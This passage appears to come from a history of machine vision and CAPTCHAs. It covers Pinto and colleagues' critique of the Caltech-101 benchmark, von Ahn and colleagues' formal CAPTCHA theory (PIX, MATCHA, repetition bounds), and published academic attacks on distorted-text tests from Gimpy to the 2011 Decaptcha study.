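A program can also score well by recognising something other than the object. In 2012, boats were among the easier categories to classify, with a best score of 85.3, but among the hardest to locate, with a best score of 24.8. Everingham and colleagues suggest that the classifiers were using the water as a cue.

Pinto and colleagues had already shown in 2008 how misleading a respected test could be. They used Caltech-101, a collection of 9,144 photographs in 101 categories, such as planes, faces and flamingos, plus one for backgrounds. Random guessing would be right less than 1 per cent of the time. Several systems had scored above 60 per cent, which many researchers took as a sign of real progress.

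The model that Pinto and colleagues entered was deliberately crude, imitating only the rough properties of V1, the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes see. Neuroscientists would expect such a model to fail at recognising objects, because the brain needs several further stages of processing to recognise them.

The model first converted each photograph to greyscale, shrank its longer side to 150 pixels, and evened out the contrast in every small neighbourhood. It then applied 96 filters at every position. Each filter responded to stripes of one width in one direction, and the set covered six widths and sixteen directions. The model set negative responses to 0 and responses above 1 to 1, then evened out the contrast again. Finally, it blurred the 96 maps of responses, one per filter, and reduced each to 30 by 30 points, which left 86,400 numbers per photograph.

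A standard statistical method compressed these numbers into as many values as there were training photographs, which was 1,530 when each of the 102 categories had 15 examples. A classifier then learned a weighted sum of these values for each category. The filters were fixed in advance. The blurring allowed for small shifts, but nothing in the model was designed to handle changes in position, size or pose.

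It got 61 per cent right with 15 training examples per category and 67 per cent with 30. This matched or beat five of the best published systems, including some with extra stages for handling image variation. A recent system that combined several methods did better. The same type of classifier working on plain grey values got only 16 and 17 per cent, so the filters helped.

To check for mistakes, Pinto and colleagues averaged the results over ten random divisions of the photographs and made sure no picture was in both the training set and the test set. When they shuffled the labels, the score fell to the level of guessing, as it should.

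Either neuroscientists had overlooked a good model of vision, or Caltech-101 was a poor test. To find out which, the researchers made a second test with only two categories, cars and planes. They generated the pictures by computer from a few three-dimensional models, so they could control exactly how much each object's position, size and rotation varied. Random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. If recognition is hard because there are many categories, this test should have been far easier than Caltech-101.

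The crude model's accuracy dropped quickly as the variation increased, eventually to 50 per cent. A shortage of examples did not cause the drop, since using 1,530 training pictures instead of the original 100 per category added only 2.7 percentage points at a middle level of variation. The result was similar on backgrounds of random noise, scrambled scenes and real scenes.

Caltech-101 contained many different objects but did not vary their appearance in a controlled way. A person had usually framed the photograph, so the object's place in it was not random. Backgrounds also tended to go with categories, such as roads with cars. A program could use such regularities without being able to recognise a car in an unusual position. Adding categories did not solve this problem. On Caltech-256, a larger successor, the crude model scored 24 per cent across 257 categories, which was competitive with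 early published results.

The two tests are good evidence that image variation makes recognition difficult, and that neither the number of categories nor the use of real photographs guarantees a hard test. Pinto and colleagues recommended running a simple model on every new test to see what score it can get without solving the problem. They wanted researchers to raise the amount of variation step by step as programs improved, rather than adopt the test with cars and planes as the new standard.

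The experiment did not show which regularities in Caltech-101 the model had used. It also did not show that the leading systems were as bad as the crude one, since only the crude one had been tested on the cars and planes. A system could have reached 60 per cent on Caltech-101 by a better method.

Pinto, Barhomi and colleagues filled this second gap in *Comparing State-of-the-Art Visual Features on Invariant Object Recognition Tasks*. They rebuilt five leading types of hand-designed feature, including edge histograms and visual words, and confirmed that each matched its published score on Caltech-101. They then tested all five on images of cars and planes in front of random natural scenes. Several did worse than the crude model, and some did worse than plain pixel values. Sparse Localized Features, a type inspired by the brain's visual system, did clearly better than the crude model.

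The ranking of the methods stayed almost the same when the researchers drew new pictures, tripled the number of training examples, replaced cars and planes with animals and boats, or used all four categories together. The ranking therefore probably did not depend on which objects they chose. But the animals in these tests were rigid computer models, which the researchers moved, resized and rotated but did not bend. A real cat also curls up and stretches, and variation of this kind had led Fleuret and Geman to make their features follow the head and the belly.

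## The 2003 theory of security from unsolved AI problems

A few cryptographers proposed that websites could base their security on unsolved problems in AI, including the recognition tasks that programs still failed. Cryptography already relied on unsolved problems. For example, common encryption systems were safe only as long as nobody discovered a fast way for an ordinary computer to find the prime factors of a very large number.

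### Naor's manuscript and Yahoo's chat rooms

The idea appears in *Verification of a human in the loop*, an unpublished manuscript from 1996 or 1997 by the cryptographer Moni Naor. Naor proposed that a web service should give each user a problem to solve before it processes a request. The problem should be easy for people, but the best known programs should fail on a noticeable share of cases. He also wanted to use such problems against junk mail.

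*AI-Complete CAPTCHAs as Zero Knowledge Proofs* (Yampolskiy, 2012) lists the properties that Naor asked for. A computer must be able to generate many problems together with their solutions. People must be able to answer quickly and with few mistakes, by choosing from a menu or typing a few characters. Programs must fail often, even if their programmers know exactly how the test generates its problems. The problem must also be short and fit into a small space on the screen. Designers still use much the same list. According to *Perceptual Gaps* (2026), the core properties of a CAPTCHA are that it is easy to generate at scale, easy for humans and hard for bots.

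The search engine AltaVista built a working test in 1997, using distorted letters. In September 2000, Yahoo's chief scientist, Udi Manber, told computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University that programs were entering Yahoo's chat rooms to advertise products and collect personal information. Manuel Blum, a cryptographer at the university, and his student Luis von Ahn responded with a set of tests they called CAPTCHAs, for "Completely Automated Public Turing Test to Tell Computers and Humans Apart". In the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a person questions a human and a machine and tries to work out which is which, but in a CAPTCHA the judge is a computer.

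Blum's group did not at first plan a formal theory. Cryptographers often prove that breaking a system is as hard as solving some well-known problem, but doing so for CAPTCHAs would need a precise definition of a hard AI problem. "We've decided not to follow that route," Blum said in April 2002, according to *Can Hard AI Problems Foil Internet Interlopers?* (Robinson, 2002). By November he hoped to prove such theorems after all.

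The definitions appeared in *CAPTCHA* (2003), by von Ahn, Blum, Nicholas Hopper and John Langford. They credited Naor with some of the crucial ideas, but noted that he had neither proposed a specific test nor formally defined one.

### The definitions

Nobody can prove that programs will never pass a test that people can pass. If the brain is a kind of computer, at least one program already passes. Von Ahn and colleagues therefore used a reduction, a method from cryptography. They assumed that programs could not solve a certain problem much better than the best existing ones, and proved that any program that passed the test could be used to solve that problem.

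In the 2003 theory, an AI problem has three parts, written (*S*, *D*, *f*). *S* is the set of all possible cases, such as distorted pictures of animals. *D* is a probability distribution, which gives each picture's chance of being selected. The function *f* gives the right answer for each picture. Some fraction of people, however small, must be able to answer correctly with a probability above a chosen level. The definition sets no time limit, so they could take even hundreds of years.

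A program *A* is a (δ, τ) solution if it never takes longer than the time τ and its chance of being right on a randomly drawn picture *x* is at least δ:

Pr[*A*(*x*) = *f*(*x*)] ≥ δ.

A problem is (δ, τ)-hard if no current program can solve at least a fraction δ of its instances within time τ each, and AI researchers agree that such a program is hard to find. If the best program can name the animal in 30 per cent of the pictures, taking one second for each, the problem is not (0.3, 1 second)-hard. It may still be (0.5, 1 second)-hard if researchers agree that a program that reaches 50 per cent at that speed is hard to find.

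The definition of a CAPTCHA uses three more numbers. A test is an (α, β, η)-CAPTCHA if it meets two conditions:

- At least a share α of people have a pass rate above β.
- Any program *B* with a pass rate above η can be turned into a (δ, τ) solution to some (δ, τ)-hard AI problem.

Another program turns *B* into a solution by running it as often as needed and working out an answer from the results. The time limit τ has to cover all these runs. With α = 0.9, β = 0.95 and η = 0.5, for example, nine out of ten people pass more than 95 per cent of the time, and a program that passed more than half the time would give researchers a solution to a hard problem. As long as the problem stays unsolved, no program can pass more than half the time.

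Only an experiment can show whether a test meets the condition on people. The result may depend on who takes part. A test that relies on colours will be hard for colour-blind people, and one that uses English words will be hard for people who don't read English.

### PIX and the gap between making and solving

One of the group's tests, PIX, used a large collection of labelled pictures of objects such as horses, tables and flowers. *Telling Humans and Computers Apart Automatically* (von Ahn, Blum and Langford, 2004) describes an early version that picked an object at random, showed six pictures of it and asked what they were. A variant, Animal-PIX, showed one distorted picture of a common animal and offered twenty answers, including monkey, horse and cow. If all twenty animals are equally common, random guessing passes one time in twenty.

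The formal version of PIX works as follows.

1. The computer draws a picture *i* from the collection *I*. A person has already given the picture a label, such as "cat".
2. It draws a distortion *t* from a set of distortions *T* and applies it to the picture.
3. It sends the user the distorted picture *t*(*i*) and a list of possible labels, and starts a timer.
4. It accepts the user if the answer matches the stored label and arrives in time.

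The computer that runs this test starts with the answer and makes a distorted picture from it, so it does not have to recognise a cat. An attacker gets only the picture and has to find the answer. A CAPTCHA needs a problem of this kind, in which a computer can produce a puzzle together with its answer but cannot recover the answer from the puzzle. Many hard AI problems do not meet this condition and are therefore useless for CAPTCHAs.

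The reduction for PIX takes one step because passing the test is the same task as solving the problem. If naming the objects in these distorted pictures is (δ, τ)-hard, no current program passes the test with probability δ or more within the time limit τ.

Cryptographers rely on a similar gap in one-way functions, which are easy to calculate but hard to reverse. Multiplying 53 by 61 to get 3,233 is quicker than finding the two factors from 3,233. With primes of several hundred digits, the multiplication is still quick, but no known method makes finding the factors practical on an ordinary computer.

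PIX differs from a one-way function in two ways. People have to be able to see through its distortions, while nobody is meant to reverse a one-way function in their head. Its answers are also harder to check. Anyone can check two proposed factors by multiplying them, but an attacker who guesses "cat" has no easy way to find out whether the guess is right. Canetti, Halevi and Steiner, in *Hardness amplification of weakly verifiable puzzles* (2005), call a puzzle *weakly verifiable* if only the party that made it can check answers efficiently. A test with few possible answers has to be weakly verifiable. If an attacker could check answers to Animal-PIX, a program could try all twenty.

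### Why the pictures are distorted

The early version of PIX was not a CAPTCHA by the group's own rules because it did not distort its pictures. Under those rules, an attacker may know everything about the test except the random choices made for each user. The code and the pictures are therefore public, and a program can find the undistorted picture in the collection and read its label.

Distorting each picture after selecting it prevents this search if there are enough possible distortions. With 10,000 pictures and 1,000 distortions, an attacker could produce all ten million results in advance and look up each challenge. Von Ahn and colleagues therefore require a set of distortions too large for a computer to search. The distortions must also defeat quick comparisons. If a program only bends a picture of a ginger cat on a green sofa, the amounts of orange and green hardly change, and an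 attacker can find the original by its colours.

But Robinson (2002), in *Up to the Challenge*, pointed out that a public collection of pictures could make PIX far easier than the AI problem behind it. To pass, a program only has to match distorted pictures to known originals. It could do this without being able to recognise a cat outside the collection, much as a nearest-neighbour classifier is always right about its own training images. Jitendra Malik, a computer vision specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Robinson that the hardest tests would show very different pictures with one idea in common. A photograph of a woman might appear with a painting of a woman in the style of Picasso and a picture of only a discarded evening gown and shoes.

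### Secret collections and the problem with text

A website could avoid this difficulty by keeping its pictures secret. Blum objected that an attacker might break into the computer that stores the collection, and that anyone who solves many challenges gradually learns what is in it. The group wanted a test's security to depend only on the difficulty of the AI problem. Under this rule, Asirra, the later test that asked users to pick out cats, was not strictly a CAPTCHA, because it depended on a private collection of photographs.

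Von Ahn and colleagues explain the rule with an imaginary test based on text. A computer has a large secret book. It either copies a paragraph from the book or generates one with the best available program, and asks the user whether the paragraph makes sense. In 2003, no program could write a whole paragraph that made sense, so people could answer easily. Programs might well fail, because the best programs for judging text were about as weak as the best ones for writing it. But anyone who obtained the book could write a program that passed the test by looking up each paragraph, without any progress in AI.

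Publishing the book makes the test useless, and there was no other source of sensible paragraphs. A program good enough to write them would probably also be good enough to judge them, and so to pass the test. Distorting the text does not help much either, because rewriting a paragraph so that it still makes sense requires some understanding of what it says, whereas a program can warp a picture of a cat without recognising the cat.

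Blind people cannot use a test based on pictures, and people who are both blind and deaf cannot use one based on sound either. A text-based test would have given them access, and von Ahn and colleagues called creating one an important open problem.

Puzzles that test reasoning were also hard to generate. The group had one, called BONGO, in which the user saw two sets of drawings that differed in some property, such as line thickness, and had to say which set a new drawing belonged to. By 2002, after years of work, Harry Foundalis, a researcher at Indiana University, had written a program that could quickly solve the underlying problem.

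### MATCHA, a test with a longer proof

A second test, MATCHA, shows why a reduction can be less reassuring than it sounds. The user sees an original picture and a distorted one, and must say whether the second was made from the first. The computer tosses a coin to decide whether the pair will match. The user passes by answering "same" to a matching pair and fails with any wrong answer. A correct "different" leads to another round with a new pair, so a person who makes no mistakes always passes eventually.

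A program that always answers "same" passes half the time, because it passes if the first pair matches and fails otherwise. A program that always answers "different" never passes.

The hard problem behind MATCHA is to find the original of a distorted picture in a collection of *n* pictures. Suppose a program *B* passes MATCHA with a probability of at least η. To find an original, another program pairs the distorted picture with each of the *n* pictures in turn and asks *B* whether they match. It then picks at random from all the pictures for which *B* answered "same". Von Ahn and colleagues prove that this finds the right picture with a probability of at least

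δ ≥ η / (1 + 2*n*(1 − η)).

With η = 0.99 and 1,000 pictures, the bottom of the fraction is 1 + 2,000 × 0.01 = 21, and the result is about 0.047. A program that passes MATCHA 99 per cent of the time is therefore guaranteed to find the right original only about 4.7 per cent of the time. The guarantee is this low because even rare mistakes add up over a large collection. The proof allows *B* to answer "same" wrongly for up to 2 per cent of the other pictures, which gives up to about 20 false matches along with the true one. This allowance is generous, since the rules of the test limit these mistakes to about 1 per cent at this pass rate. Using that figure raises the guarantee to about 9 per cent.

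The table gives the guaranteed success according to the published bound, with random guessing for comparison.

| Pass rate on MATCHA | 100 pictures | 1,000 pictures | 10,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.3% | 0.45% | 0.045% |
| 99% | 33% | 4.7% | 0.49% |
| 99.9% | 83% | 33% | 4.8% |
| Random guess at the original | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |

All of these results are better than guessing, but most are far from solving the problem. This matters for security because a website needs to reason in the opposite direction, from the difficulty of the problem to a limit on how often programs can pass the test. Suppose researchers agree that no program can find the right original among 1,000 pictures even 5 per cent of the time. Rearranging the formula shows only that no program can pass MATCHA more than about 99.1 per cent of the time. People would have to pass more often than that for the proof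 to guarantee them any advantage. Programs might do much worse, but the proof does not rule out one that passes 98 per cent of the time.

The theorem as printed gives a much lower limit, about 5 per cent in this example. This must be a misprint, since always answering "same" passes half the time. The researchers described MATCHA as somewhat impractical and PIX as very practical.

### Repeating a test

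A test that separates people from programs imperfectly can still be useful if the website repeats it. Suppose people pass 90 per cent of the time and programs 10 per cent. The website gives each user three challenges and accepts anyone who passes at least two. A person's chance of being accepted is

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972,

and a program's chance is

0.1³ + 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.001 + 0.027 = 0.028.

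Both kinds of error fall from 10 per cent to 2.8 per cent. Requiring two passes out of two would let programs through only 1 per cent of the time, but it would turn away 19 per cent of people.

In general, the chance of passing exactly *i* out of *m* challenges with a pass rate *p* is

C(*m*, *i*) × *p*<sup>*i*</sup> × (1 − *p*)<sup>*m*−*i*</sup>,

where C(*m*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* challenges from *m*. Adding this up for every *i* at or above the pass mark gives the chance of being accepted. Von Ahn and colleagues note that if people do better than programs by any margin at all, enough repetitions will make both kinds of error as small as the website wants.

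The number of challenges needed is roughly proportional to 1/(β − η)², so halving the margin requires about four times as many. If people pass 95 per cent of the time and programs 85 per cent, the website needs at least 93 challenges, with a pass mark of 85, to keep both errors below 5 per cent. It then accepts 95.7 per cent of people and 4.96 per cent of programs. At five seconds per challenge, the test would add nearly eight minutes to opening an email account.

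Repetition helps to distinguish people from programs only if people already pass a single challenge more often. If both pass 90 per cent of the time, both pass the test with three challenges 97.2 per cent of the time. If programs are better than people, repetition makes the test favour programs even more. Repetition also doesn't help people who cannot do the task at all, such as a blind user, who will fail every picture. In the definition, repetition improves β and η but doesn't change α, the share of people who can use the test.

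These calculations assume the user gets the challenges one after another. Showing them all at once is quicker but harder to analyse, because a program might gain something by working on them together. Canetti and colleagues proved that it gains essentially nothing if it has to answer every challenge correctly. If no efficient program can solve one challenge with a probability much above ε, none can solve *n* challenges together with a probability much above ε<sup>*n*</sup>.

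Requiring every answer to be right is hard on people too. With twelve puzzles, a person who solves each one 95 per cent of the time would solve them all only 54 per cent of the time, while a program that solves each one 85 per cent of the time would succeed 14 per cent of the time. A website would therefore want to allow a few mistakes. *Chernoff-type Direct Product Theorems* (Impagliazzo, Jaiswal and Kabanets, 2007) gave the first proof that a pass mark allowing some mistakes also works for puzzles shown together.

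The proof relies on puzzles being easier to make than to solve. It starts with a program that does too well on whole sets of puzzles and uses it to build a solver for a single puzzle. The solver hides the real puzzle among others that it has generated itself, so it already has their answers. If the program makes few mistakes on those, the solver accepts its answer to the real puzzle. If the program makes many, the solver usually discards the answer and tries again with a new set. This solver would be right more often than any program is assumed to be on one puzzle, which is a contradiction.

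The guarantee was too weak for a website to use directly. If programs can solve 85 per cent of puzzles and the pass mark is 90 per cent, the formula requires more than 94,000 puzzles to limit their chance of passing to 5 per cent. Charanjit Jutla later improved the bound to match the standard one for independent trials, according to *General Hardness Amplification of Predicates and Puzzles* (2010).

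### Hardness by agreement

The theory does not predict how long a hard problem will stay hard. It defines a problem as hard if nobody has solved it and AI researchers agree that it is difficult. Yampolskiy remarks that this makes hardness a matter of "democratic consensus".

Von Ahn and colleagues replied that cryptographers also depend on agreement that a problem is hard. Nobody had proved that factoring large numbers was difficult, and a quantum computer might make it easy. Other researchers had already proposed a machine to factor numbers of 1,024 binary digits, with materials costing about ten million dollars. But von Ahn and colleagues admitted that many AI researchers expected every hard AI problem to be solved eventually. Blum, who was one of them, told Robinson that people had once thought no program would ever play expert chess. Robinson also reported that the group did not really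 consider the problems behind its CAPTCHAs hard.

Experts also disagreed about the near future. In *Human Interactive Proofs and Document Image Analysis*, Baird and Popat (2002) wrote that the gap between human and machine vision was wide and only slowly narrowing. That year, Malik predicted that he could defeat Yahoo's test of distorted words fairly easily, and he and his student Greg Mori did so within months. *Foundations, Properties, and Security Applications of Puzzles* (2019) still found a significant gap between human and artificial intelligence, while *aCAPTCHA* (2026) describes the assumption behind traditional CAPTCHAs as broken.

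The best defence of the theory is that a CAPTCHA has to work only for a short time, whereas an encrypted message may need to stay secret for decades, even from programs nobody has written yet. A program that passes a website's test tomorrow cannot cast extra votes in a poll that closed today. The website can also switch to a different test if another suitable problem is available.

CAPTCHA designers cannot simply make an old problem harder, as cryptographers can. If 1,024-bit numbers become too easy to factor, cryptographers can switch to 2,048-bit numbers, which slows honest users a little and attackers enormously. AI problems have no equivalent of key length. Von Ahn and colleagues suggest repetition as a rough substitute, but each additional challenge takes a person more time and effort than it takes a program. Stronger distortion makes the pictures harder for people to recognise as well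 as for programs.

### The win-win argument

Von Ahn and colleagues argued that a CAPTCHA would be useful even if somebody broke it, because breaking it would mean solving a useful AI problem. Until then, websites could use it to tell people from programs. They called this a win-win situation and joked about "lazy cryptographers" who would get other people, including malicious programmers, to do AI research for them. They contrasted CAPTCHAs with factoring, where a fast method would be useful mainly for breaking codes.

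The paper names several uses for a program that could recognise distorted pictures and sounds. A museum curator could find out which painting a photograph showed, and a copyright owner could search the web for altered copies of a song or picture. The paper also describes in detail how people could use such a program to send secret messages in ordinary photographs, even if a censor distorts every picture on the way.

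To send a single secret bit, 0 or 1, Alice and Bob agree on a secret key that assigns a 0 or a 1 to each label, with a fresh assignment for every photograph in the series. Alice draws two photographs at random. If the label of the first stands for the bit she wants to send, she sends that photograph, and otherwise she sends the second, whatever it stands for. Bob's program recognises the object despite the distortion and looks up its bit. With a recognition rate of δ, and a probability *c* that two random photographs have the same label, he gets the right bit with a probability of about

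1/2 + δ(1 − *c*)/4.

With twenty equally common animals and perfect recognition, this is about 74 per cent. Alice therefore sends several photographs for each bit, and Bob takes the majority result. The censor sees only photographs that look like a random selection. A program that broke PIX would make the method more efficient, because better recognition reduces the number of photographs needed.

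The win-win argument is weak because the reduction applies only to one collection of pictures and one set of distortions. A program that passes PIX has solved the problem of labelling those pictures, which may be much narrower than recognising objects. The argument was even weaker for the tests in commercial use. Von Ahn and colleagues acknowledged that they had no proof that a program that passed Yahoo's test could read words distorted in other ways. They urged AI researchers to look for general solutions, but someone who only wants many free email accounts has no reason to do so. Malik thought that someone could probably write a dedicated program for each of the group's tests, but that the effort would be wasted because a small change to the test would defeat the program.

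The first major break supported the argument. Malik and Mori's program used a general technique for recognising shapes, and it passed Yahoo's test more than 80 per cent of the time. Blum was "impressed" and "grateful", Robinson reported. Manber, who had to protect Yahoo's accounts, was pleased as an academic, but said that "with my Yahoo hat on, there's more work to be done". A break like this benefits AI researchers but leaves the website without a working test. Malik and Mori were academics who had taken up a public challenge, and they published their method. A spammer with a working program would have had good reason to keep it secret.

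A third possibility was that a website's problem continued and AI made no progress. After Yahoo introduced its test, abuse of its accounts kept increasing. Manber was not sure how the abusers got past the test, but at least some of the companies seemed to be paying people to open accounts for hours every day. He pointed out that one person could solve hundreds of CAPTCHAs in a day.

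## Distorted words as a test, from AltaVista to reCAPTCHA

Every commercial CAPTCHA that Baird and Popat knew of in 2002 asked people to read distorted text. Text had practical advantages over photographs. Someone might call a picture of a cat a kitten or a tabby, but a string of letters has one right answer, and every letter has a key on the keyboard. A computer can also generate text tests without a collection of labelled pictures. Eight characters drawn from 26 letters and ten digits give about 2.8 trillion possible strings.

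### AltaVista's filter

The search engine AltaVista let anyone submit the address of a web page for its index. Some people wrote programs that submitted large numbers of addresses, some repeatedly, to push their sites up the rankings. In 1997 AltaVista's chief scientist, Andrei Broder, and his colleagues developed a filter that showed each user a string of characters in mixed typefaces, like a ransom note. According to *The Surprising Secrets Behind Those CAPTCHA Images*, they studied their office scanner's manual, which explained how to make text easy for software to read, and did the opposite.

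AltaVista's patent, *Method for selectively restricting access to computer systems*, describes how the website's computer runs the test.

1. It draws a string of random characters, for example eight. It gives each one a random typeface, stretches and rotates them, and puts them on a confusing background such as a maze.
2. It sends the user this picture, the time, the user's request and a code. It calculates the code from the right answer, the time, the request and a secret that only the website knows.
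3. The user types an answer, and the browser returns it with the other values.
4. The website calculates the code again, using the typed answer in place of the right one. If the two codes match and less than five minutes have passed, it accepts the request.

The code comes from a one-way function, so it doesn't reveal the answer, and the website doesn't have to store answers while it waits for users to reply. If the function didn't also use a secret, an attacker could try millions of strings on his own computer until one produced the right code. Including the request in the function's input stops him from solving one picture and using the answer to submit a different page.

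Broder told Baird and Popat that the filter had reduced automatic submissions by more than 95 per cent. This was the company's own figure, and the filter only had to stop ordinary text-reading software, not a program written specially to defeat it.

### Gimpy and EZ-Gimpy

Blum's group at Carnegie Mellon developed a harder test, Gimpy. It showed ten English words, some repeated, overlapping in pairs, and the user had to type any three. At the time, programs were opening thousands of Yahoo email accounts every minute. Yahoo adopted a simpler version of Gimpy, EZ-Gimpy, which showed only one word.

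To make an EZ-Gimpy challenge, a program picks one of 561 words, prints it in a random typeface, bends the image and adds lines, textures or noise. This takes very little computing. *Building Segmentation Based Human-Friendly Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)* (Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues, 2005) reports that a desktop computer of the time could produce over 300 eight-character challenges a second. HIP was another name for a CAPTCHA.

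Designers often judged such tests by whether commercial software could read them. Baird and two colleagues at Berkeley did this with PessimalPrint, a test that imitated bad printing and scanning. They tried it on ten graduate students and three commercial programs, and found settings at which the students read every word and the programs read none. But the commercial programs were designed to read clean pages, and an attacker could write one for distorted words.

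### Why separating the letters is hard

To read a line of text, a program has to find where each character begins and ends, which researchers call segmentation, and decide which character it is. In clean print, white gaps separate most of the letters. If the letters touch, the two tasks depend on each other. An "r" touching an "n" looks like an "m", and a "c" touching an "l" looks like a "d". The program cannot cut the first shape in the right place without knowing that it contains an "r", and it cannot recognise the "r" without first cutting the shape. The same difficulty had arisen in Papert's 1966 plan, with objects and their backgrounds.

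Scanning software had trouble separating letters long before anyone made them hard to separate on purpose. *Comparison of Human and Machine Word Recognition* describes separating letters in poor documents as at least as big a problem as recognising them, because letters merge on dark pages and break into pieces on light ones.

A program can try to escape the circle by testing for every letter at every position, but this takes a lot of computing and produces false matches. *Using Machine Learning to Break Visual Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)* (Chellapilla and Simard, 2004) gives the example of an eight-character string for which a program finds 20 candidates, leaving 125,970 ways to choose eight of them. Training does not easily remove the false matches, because a training set can include every letter in many forms but not everything that isn't a letter, such as the right half of an "o"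 joined to the left half of a "k".

### Mori and Malik's shape matching

Mori and Malik (2003), in *Recognizing Objects in Adversarial Clutter*, used the dictionary to get around this problem. Their method was based on a description of shapes called a shape context. The program picks a point on an edge and counts how many other edge points lie in each direction and at each distance from it. The counting areas are small near the point and larger further away, so points in the same place on a letter and a slightly bent version of it have similar counts.

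Their first program for EZ-Gimpy began with single letters. It compared points in the picture with about 2,600 stored shape contexts, roughly 100 for each letter of the alphabet, and listed possible letters and their positions. It then looked for words that these letters could spell from left to right. Most combinations were nonsense, so the program kept a dictionary word only if every group of three neighbouring letters appeared somewhere among the candidate letters. For "profit", these groups are "pro", "rof", "ofi" and "fit".

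This check was very effective and usually left between one and ten words. A picture typically produced about 1,000 of the 17,576 possible groups of three letters. If these were chosen at random, all four groups from "profit" would appear in only about one picture in 100,000. The program compared the remaining words more carefully by bending stored letters to fit the picture, and chose the word with the best average fit. It got 158 of 191 test pictures right, or 83 per cent.

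A second program looked for whole words and got 176 right, or 92 per cent. Of the two programs, Mori and Malik used only this one on Gimpy, where overlapping words made single letters illegible even to people. Because the beginnings and ends of words were usually the clearest parts, the program used the first or last two letters to shortlist about 20 of the 411 words in Gimpy's dictionary, and then compared complete words. After guessing one word of an overlapping pair, it removed the edges that belonged to that word and looked for the other.

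Mori and Malik's program named at least one word correctly in 92 per cent of the Gimpy pictures, two in 75 per cent, and the required three in 33 per cent. They tested it on only 24 pictures and it passed on eight, so its true pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18 to 53 per cent. Even a pass rate of 18 per cent would have made the test useless against a program that can try thousands of times.

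EZ-Gimpy's small dictionary was itself a weakness, because a program that ignored the picture and always typed the same word would have passed about once in 561 attempts. Several websites avoided this by using random strings.

### Machines against people on single characters

Chellapilla and Simard, who worked at Microsoft, attacked six commercial tests without using a dictionary. They labelled 2,500 challenges from each test by hand. They wrote a separate program for each test to find the characters, because each website used different clutter. To recognise the characters, they trained a convolutional network with the same design for every test.

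If the program correctly separates the characters in a share *s* of the challenges, and the network recognises a share *r* of the separated characters, the pass rate for *n* characters is about *s* × *r*<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Test | Challenges separated correctly | Characters recognised after separation | Average length | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mailblocks | 88.8% | 95.9% | 7 | 66.2% |
| Register.com | 95.4% | 87.1% | 5 | 47.8% |
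| Yahoo, second version | 58.4% | 95.2% | 5 | 45.7% |
| Yahoo, EZ-Gimpy | 56.2% | 90.3% | 4.8 | 34.4% |
| Ticketmaster | 16.6% | 82.3% | 6.23 | 4.9% |
| Google | 10.2% | 89.3% | 6.5 | 4.9% |

Google's test was among the hardest because its letters often touched. The program would have passed only 10 per cent of Google's challenges even if it had recognised letters perfectly, but 48 per cent if it had separated them perfectly. All six tests fell far short of the designers' target that a program should pass no more than once in 10,000 attempts.

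The Microsoft researchers then tested whether people were better than programs at recognising a single distorted character. For *Computers beat Humans at Single Character Recognition* (Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues, 2005), they showed 44 employees of a software company characters in separate boxes, so nobody had to work out where one character ended and the next began. Seven experiments used different kinds of distortion or clutter, each at several strengths. The researchers trained convolutional networks on 90,000 characters at a time and tested them on another 10,000.

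The networks did as well as people or better in all seven experiments. Neither had difficulty with characters cut into pieces by thin lines in the background colour. The largest differences came with heavy distortion. When small ripples bent the characters' strokes, people did poorly at a strength of 60 or more, while the network still recognised over 99.5 per cent at 60 and over 96 per cent at 80. Thick lines across the characters were hardest for both, because they covered so much of their shapes.

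The networks had been trained on thousands of characters with the same kind of distortion, and the employees had no such practice, so the result does not show that networks were better at reading in general. The comparison was still the right one for security, because an attacker can train a network on a website's distortions, but the website can't give its visitors the same practice.

People also have little room for mistakes. To pass an eight-character challenge 90 per cent of the time, a person has to read each character correctly 98.7 per cent of the time. Making the characters harder to recognise would therefore have kept out people before it kept out programs.

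Designers instead had to rely on programs having trouble separating the letters. Microsoft added arcs that looked like parts of letters to the test on its Hotmail email service, so that a program would find many false characters. This did not work for long either, and *Video CAPTCHAs* mentions reports of programs that passed Hotmail's test up to 60 per cent of the time. Google pushed the letters together to make it harder to tell where one ended and the next began.

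### reCAPTCHA and words that scanners misread

In 2007 von Ahn and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon introduced reCAPTCHA, which made use of the effort people spent solving CAPTCHAs. Libraries and companies were scanning old books and using software to turn the scans into text. On faded or smeared pages, the software misread or failed to read up to one word in five, according to Scientific American's *If You Use the Web, You May Have Already Been Enlisted*. Paying people to type these words was expensive.

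reCAPTCHA showed them to web users. This seems to break the rule that the computer must know the answer to its own puzzle, since nobody had yet read the word. The solution was to show two distorted words together. The computer knew one of them, the control word, and used it to decide whether the user passed. If the user got the control word right, the answer to the other word was probably honest too, as long as the user could not tell which was which.

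For an unknown word, reCAPTCHA accepted a reading only after several people had given it. If each person independently misread a word 5 per cent of the time, the first two people would make the same mistake at most 0.25 per cent of the time. The Christian Science Monitor's *reCaptcha* (2009) reports that in practice the method transcribed 99.1 per cent of words correctly, about as many as professional transcribers. Von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues' *reCAPTCHA* also gives a word accuracy of more than 99 per cent.

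By early 2009, more than 100,000 websites used the free service, and the project was copying up to 2,000 books a week. Google bought it that September, according to EduTechWiki's *reCaptcha* (2013). The words also seemed a good choice for security because scanning software had already failed to read them. Like AltaVista, though, the project was relying on the failure of software that was not written to defeat a CAPTCHA.

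### Fifteen tests in 2011

Bursztein, Martin and Mitchell (2011), in *Text-based CAPTCHA Strengths and Weaknesses*, checked how well the industry had applied these lessons. They collected 11,000 challenges from each of 15 popular tests and paid people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to label them. Their program, Decaptcha, cleaned up each picture, separated the characters, recognised them and, where it could, corrected the spelling. For each test, they trained it on 500 challenges and then tested it on 1,000 new ones.

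The researchers called a test broken if at least 1 per cent of Decaptcha's answers were right, not counting the challenges it skipped. They considered the older target of one in 10,000 too ambitious, since random guessing can sometimes do that well. By their standard, Decaptcha broke 13 of the 15 tests.

| Main defence | Share of Decaptcha's answers that were right |
|---|---|
| Confusing background | Captcha.net 73%, NIH 72%, Blizzard 70%, Authorize 66%, Reddit 42%, Skyrock 2% |
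| Lines through the text | Slashdot 35%, Digg 20%, CNN 16% |
| Crowded letters | Megaupload 93%, eBay 43%, Baidu 5%, Google 0%, reCAPTCHA 0% |
| Not classified | Wikipedia 25% |

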